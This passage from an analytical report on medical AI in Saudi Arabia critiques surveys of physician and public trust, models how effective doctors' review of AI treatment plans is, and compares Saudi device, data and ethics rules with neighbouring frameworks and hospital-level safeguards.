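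In their discussion, the researchers write that people outside healthcare were more accepting of AI in administrative and diagnostic roles than in direct contact with patients, but they report no results for separate roles. The claim is plausible and needs its own question in a future survey. They also write that younger people were more aware of AI, although their results show greater knowledge among people over 38.

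### Physicians who trust AI and want it supervised

For *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, Alhazmi surveyed 201 people who described themselves as physicians, also in early 2025.

| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust AI recommendations in clinical decisions | 82.1% |
| AI will always need human oversight | 63.7% |
| AI could harm relationships with patients | 52.2% |
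| Patients must always know when AI is involved in their diagnosis or treatment | 85.1% |
| Physicians should answer for errors caused by using AI | 38.8% |

At least 45.8% of respondents both trusted AI recommendations and thought AI would always need oversight. Their answers are therefore evidence of trust in AI that makes recommendations to a doctor, but little evidence of trust in AI that works alone. The 82.1% who trusted AI recommendations includes 32.8% who trusted them only partially.

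Some of the respondents may not have been physicians. Saudi doctors usually finish medical school and their internship year at about 25, but 19 respondents were aged 18 to 25 and all of them reported at least three years of experience. Fifteen of the 19 had a diploma as their highest qualification. Alhazmi's text and table also give different qualifications for the same 66 people, an associate degree in one and a master's in the other. He advertised the survey on hospital posters and social media, so nurses, technicians or students could have answered.

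Excluding everyone who was under 26 or had only a diploma would remove 23 people. The share of the remaining 178 who trusted AI would be between 79.8% and 92.7%, depending on how those 23 answered. The main result would still hold, but if those 23 were not physicians, other respondents may not have been either.

Alhazmi's abstract reports that 25.9% of respondents had used AI in the previous year, but this result is missing from his results section. His introduction quotes the same percentage from the Jeddah survey, so the abstract may repeat it by mistake. If the figure is right, most respondents had not used AI in the previous year, yet 91.5% reported always discussing alternatives with patients before asking for consent to use it, so many were presumably describing what they would do rather than what they had done.

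### Human review

A reviewing doctor can notice what the program could not, such as a patient's pallor or a symptom she was too embarrassed to type. But if the doctor sees only what the program recorded, or has no time to disagree, review can reassure patients without protecting them much.

An invented example illustrates how much the way doctors check AI treatment plans matters. An AI system writes plans for 1,000 patients, and 30 of the plans are wrong. A doctor who examines each patient before reading the plan catches 24 of the 30, while a doctor who only reads the plans catches 9. Each doctor also mistakenly changes 1% of the 970 good plans, adding about 10 errors.

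| | Wrong plans that reach patients |
|---|---|
| No review | 30 |
| Doctor examines the patient first | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| Doctor only reads the plan | 21 + 10 = 31 |

Patients do slightly worse with the second doctor's review than with no review. But patients in both reviewed groups are told that a doctor approved their plan, and the two groups may trust their plans equally. Such a review can increase trust without making the system more trustworthy.

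In the Jeddah survey, 24 of the 53 physicians who had used clinical AI reported that errors or accidents had occurred while they worked with it. The survey did not cover who noticed the errors, whether the software or the doctor had made them, or whether patients were harmed.

A hospital could measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes by adding invented cases with known mistakes to their queue. If a doctor caught 15 of 50, the detection rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 44%. The hospital should also include correct plans, to find out how often reviewers make them worse.

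The order of work matters too. A doctor who assesses the images alone before seeing the AI's answer may review that answer more independently. Schaffernak and colleagues included this order in one version of their stories, but their experiments measured trust, not the number of errors caught.

### Disclosure and consent

Disclosure means telling patients that AI is involved, and consent means letting them refuse it. If a nurse tells a woman with diabetes that a program will read the photographs of her eyes, the woman can mention her cataract, ask how often the program misses disease, or request a specialist.

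These benefits depend on how clinics inform patients and ask for consent. A notice that the clinic "uses AI" does not help a patient judge whether to rely on the result. Consent means little if refusing AI means waiting four months for a specialist. Patients may also sign without understanding, since only 62.2% of Alhazmi's respondents thought their patients fully understood existing consent forms. Although 82.1% wanted forms to mention AI recommendations, adding a paragraph about AI to a long form would probably not help.

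Doctors may also lose patients by disclosing that they use AI. In Chen and Cui's experiment, Americans were less willing to see a doctor who used AI, which gives doctors a reason not to disclose it. Most of Alhazmi's respondents supported disclosure in principle, but 70.1% reported barriers to obtaining consent. A standard explanation, written by the hospital and given to every patient, would reduce the pressure on individual doctors.

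### A named person responsible for errors

Naming a responsible person gives the patient someone to ask for an explanation and gives that person a reason to check the AI carefully. This fails if the person has no control over what went wrong. Suppose a software update makes the eye-screening program miss more disease. No single doctor would see enough patients to notice, but the hospital could find the change by comparing results before and after the update.

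Physicians seem reluctant to accept the responsibility that oversight implies. In Alhazmi's survey, 128 respondents thought AI would always need human oversight, and 78 thought physicians should be accountable for its errors. At least 50 people, a quarter of the sample, thought oversight necessary without agreeing that physicians should be accountable. Some may think the hospital or the manufacturer should be accountable instead.

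A fairer arrangement would make the doctor responsible for the examination and the decision, the hospital for choosing and monitoring the software, and the manufacturer for how the software performs. An injured patient would still need a single contact, because she cannot be expected to work out which of the three caused her injury.

### Data protection

Data protection limits who can see a patient's information and how they can use it. It can prevent embarrassment, discrimination and commercial use of medical records, but it doesn't make a diagnosis more accurate. For example, a hospital could store every eye photograph securely and still miss a third of the diseased eyes.

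The usual safeguards also fail when information leaves the hospital's systems. A doctor who pastes a patient's history into a chatbot on her own phone may send it to a company the hospital has no contract with. An approved tool that works well might prevent this better than a ban. The hospital has no control over patients who type their own symptoms into chatbots.

### What Saudi rules require

Saudi Arabia has no law specifically on AI, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Medical AI comes under rules on devices and personal data, along with non-binding ethical guidelines.

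The most recent device rules are SFDA's *Requirements for Safe Use of Medical Devices Inside Healthcare Facilities* (30 July 2026). Hospitals must use only devices with SFDA marketing authorisation, use them only for the approved purpose, train the people who operate them and report incidents immediately. The rules do not mention AI, but SFDA's definition of a medical device includes software.

The reporting rule may not cover harm from errors that a program was expected to make. The SFDA defines an adverse event as a defect, malfunction or change in performance that could contribute to death or serious injury. A program that misses 7% of cancers, the same rate its manufacturer found in testing, has not obviously malfunctioned. The hospital would need to count missed cancers separately to know how many patients are affected.

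The SFDA's *Guidance on Digital Health Products* (2025) separates administrative software, such as appointment and billing systems, from medical devices. Medical devices include programs that monitor patients and warn of abnormal conditions, and note-taking tools that suggest diagnoses. A note-taking tool could therefore become a regulated device when its manufacturer adds a feature that suggests diagnoses.

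Classification as a medical device depends on the use the manufacturer intends. A general chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical purposes may therefore fall outside the device rules, even if thousands of people use it for diagnosis. If so, device regulation would be weakest where patients have the least supervision.

For AI that does count as a device, SFDA's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML)* (2022) sets out what manufacturers should show before sale. SFDA was still listing guidance with the same reference number on its website in August 2026, as *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023). The 2022 text states that AI devices aim to improve users' performance, "not to replace them". It asks manufacturers to:

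- compare clinicians working with the device and without it, instead of setting clinicians against the device alone;
- test foreign products locally and report performance for relevant groups of patients;
- use test data in which the disease is about as common as in the real population;
- check that the screen design does not unduly influence the user.

The Jeddah mammography study by Aljondi and colleagues does not meet these expectations, because it compared the program with radiologists and nearly half of its examinations showed cancer. It was academic research, not an application for authorisation, but it shows why published accuracy figures may not give the regulator the information it needs.

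SDAIA, the national data and AI authority, has also published ethics principles for all sectors. LegalcommunityMENA's *Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles 2.0* lists seven: fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefits, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, and accountability. GCC BDI, an institute for company directors in the Gulf, notes that the first version allowed exceptions for systems that protected public health. The current version does not, so a hospital can no longer cite a health benefit to justify ignoring the principles. However, CMS describes SDAIA's guidelines as non-binding unless another law makes them enforceable.

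The Personal Data Protection Law is binding. It gives people rights over their data and restricts transfers abroad, which affects hospitals that use foreign AI services. According to the website Agent Liability, the law has been fully enforced since 14 September 2024.

These rules cover the four conditions unevenly.

| Condition | What Saudi rules provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | SFDA expects a defined role for clinicians and safeguards for review and intervention | Whether a hospital's reviewers catch errors |
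| Disclosure | SDAIA has a transparency principle, and SFDA expects documentation that helps clinicians understand the device | What a doctor should tell the patient |
| Responsible person | SDAIA's principles ask organisations to nominate people to AI ethics roles, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, and SFDA requires an officer to report device incidents | Who answers to an injured patient |
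| Data protection | The Personal Data Protection Law applies | How to stop staff from using unapproved chatbots |

Health authorities in neighbouring countries wrote more specific rules in 2026. Kuwait's health ministry told staff in its facilities not to base a diagnosis, treatment or prescription solely on the output of AI language tools, as Al-Abdullah (2026) reports in *Ministry of Health regulates the use of artificial intelligence in health practice*. Emirates 24|7's *DoH publishes AI Clinician Framework to guide responsible research* (2026) describes an Abu Dhabi framework for AI that performs clinical work, under which physicians remain accountable.

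The Kuwaiti rule would allow a doctor to use a chatbot's suggestion alongside an examination but not instead of one. A similar Saudi rule would cover general chatbots whether or not they count as medical devices.

### The gap between policy and hospital practice

Al-Eqtisadiah's *Study: Saudi Arabia can link health AI to safety guarantees* (2026) summarises an October 2026 study on what hospitals should do after they buy an AI system. The study is by Ameed Khalid Abdulhamid, a visiting professor at the University of East London who lives in Saudi Arabia.

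Abdulhamid analysed published data from 50 countries in the World Health Organization's European region. Of these, 64% used AI to assist diagnosis, but only 8% had liability standards for AI or guidance on applying existing ones. At least 28 countries therefore used diagnostic AI without such standards or guidance. Legal uncertainty was a barrier to adoption for 86% of all 50 countries. Abdulhamid makes clear that the figures do not describe Saudi hospitals.

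He recommends six safeguards: clear responsibility, local testing, competent staff, continuous monitoring, investigation of incidents and the authority to suspend a system. A nurse who notices that a program has started to miss obvious disease needs to know whom to call, and that person needs the power to switch it off. The hospital also needs a way to keep treating patients while the program is off.

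Abdulhamid proposes a 90-day review. In the first 30 days, a hospital lists its AI tools and names someone responsible for each. It then examines the riskiest ones, including whether there is evidence that they suit its patients, how staff are trained and how incidents are reported. By day 90, it tests its procedure for suspending a tool and reports unresolved problems to its board. A list based on purchasing records would miss the chatbots on doctors' phones, so the hospital should ask staff what they use and promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer.

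The plan is sensible, but it is expert advice based on published evidence. Researchers could test it by introducing the review at some hospitals before others and comparing how quickly each group detects faults planted in test cases.

### Which advice researchers have tested

Saudi trust studies usually recommend improving patient-centred care, training staff, explaining the tool and presenting AI as support. The evidence for these measures varies a good deal.

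Alharbi and colleagues suggest improving patient-centred care, but they did not test this, and their figures don't show whether it would raise or lower trust in AI. Clinics have good reasons to improve care whatever the effect on trust.

Training is popular. A quarter of Alhazmi's respondents suggested workshops, 23.4% online courses and 21.9% hands-on experience. Alhazmi recorded these preferences but did not test whether any of the training worked. Alhindi and colleagues found that people who reported knowing more about AI accepted it more, but this may be because people who like AI read more about it.

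Alhazmi hopes that training and other measures could bring support for AI among clinicians to 100%. That would be a poor target, because a hospital needs staff who will object when a program is wrong. A trial of training should measure whether clinicians accept correct results and reject incorrect ones, because this is a better measure of calibrated trust than a rise in average support.

Explaining an AI tool can mean describing how it works or how well it works. McGrath and colleagues' experiments support describing how well it works. Physicians surveyed in Jeddah had similar priorities, with 76% saying that accuracy could influence their willingness to use clinical AI and 36% saying the same of being able to interpret its output. A physician who thinks current systems are inaccurate could still say that accuracy matters, so the 76% is not the share who consider AI accurate, although the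 survey's abstract gives that impression and Alhazmi repeats it.

*Presenting AI as support* is backed by the most direct experimental evidence, from Longoni and colleagues and Schaffernak and colleagues. Neither team studied Saudi patients, and both relied largely on imagined cases. The description must also be true, because a clinic that calls its AI "support" when a doctor signs hundreds of plans without seeing the patients would gain their trust by misleading them.

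A Saudi clinic that wanted to introduce the eye-screening program could act on this evidence in the following order:

1. Confirm that SFDA has authorised the program for this use, and test it on the clinic's own patients, with separate results for people with cataracts.
2. Have a specialist read a random sample of the photographs before seeing the program's answers, including photographs in which it finds no disease.
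3. Tell every patient in ordinary Arabic what the program does, how often it misses disease in people like her and how to see a specialist instead.
4. Give her the name of someone who will handle a complaint, and give that person the authority to suspend the program.
5. Repeat the accuracy test after each major software update, and change what patients hear if the results change.

The third step could lead more patients with cataracts to ask for a specialist, so the clinic should arrange extra appointments before it starts telling them.
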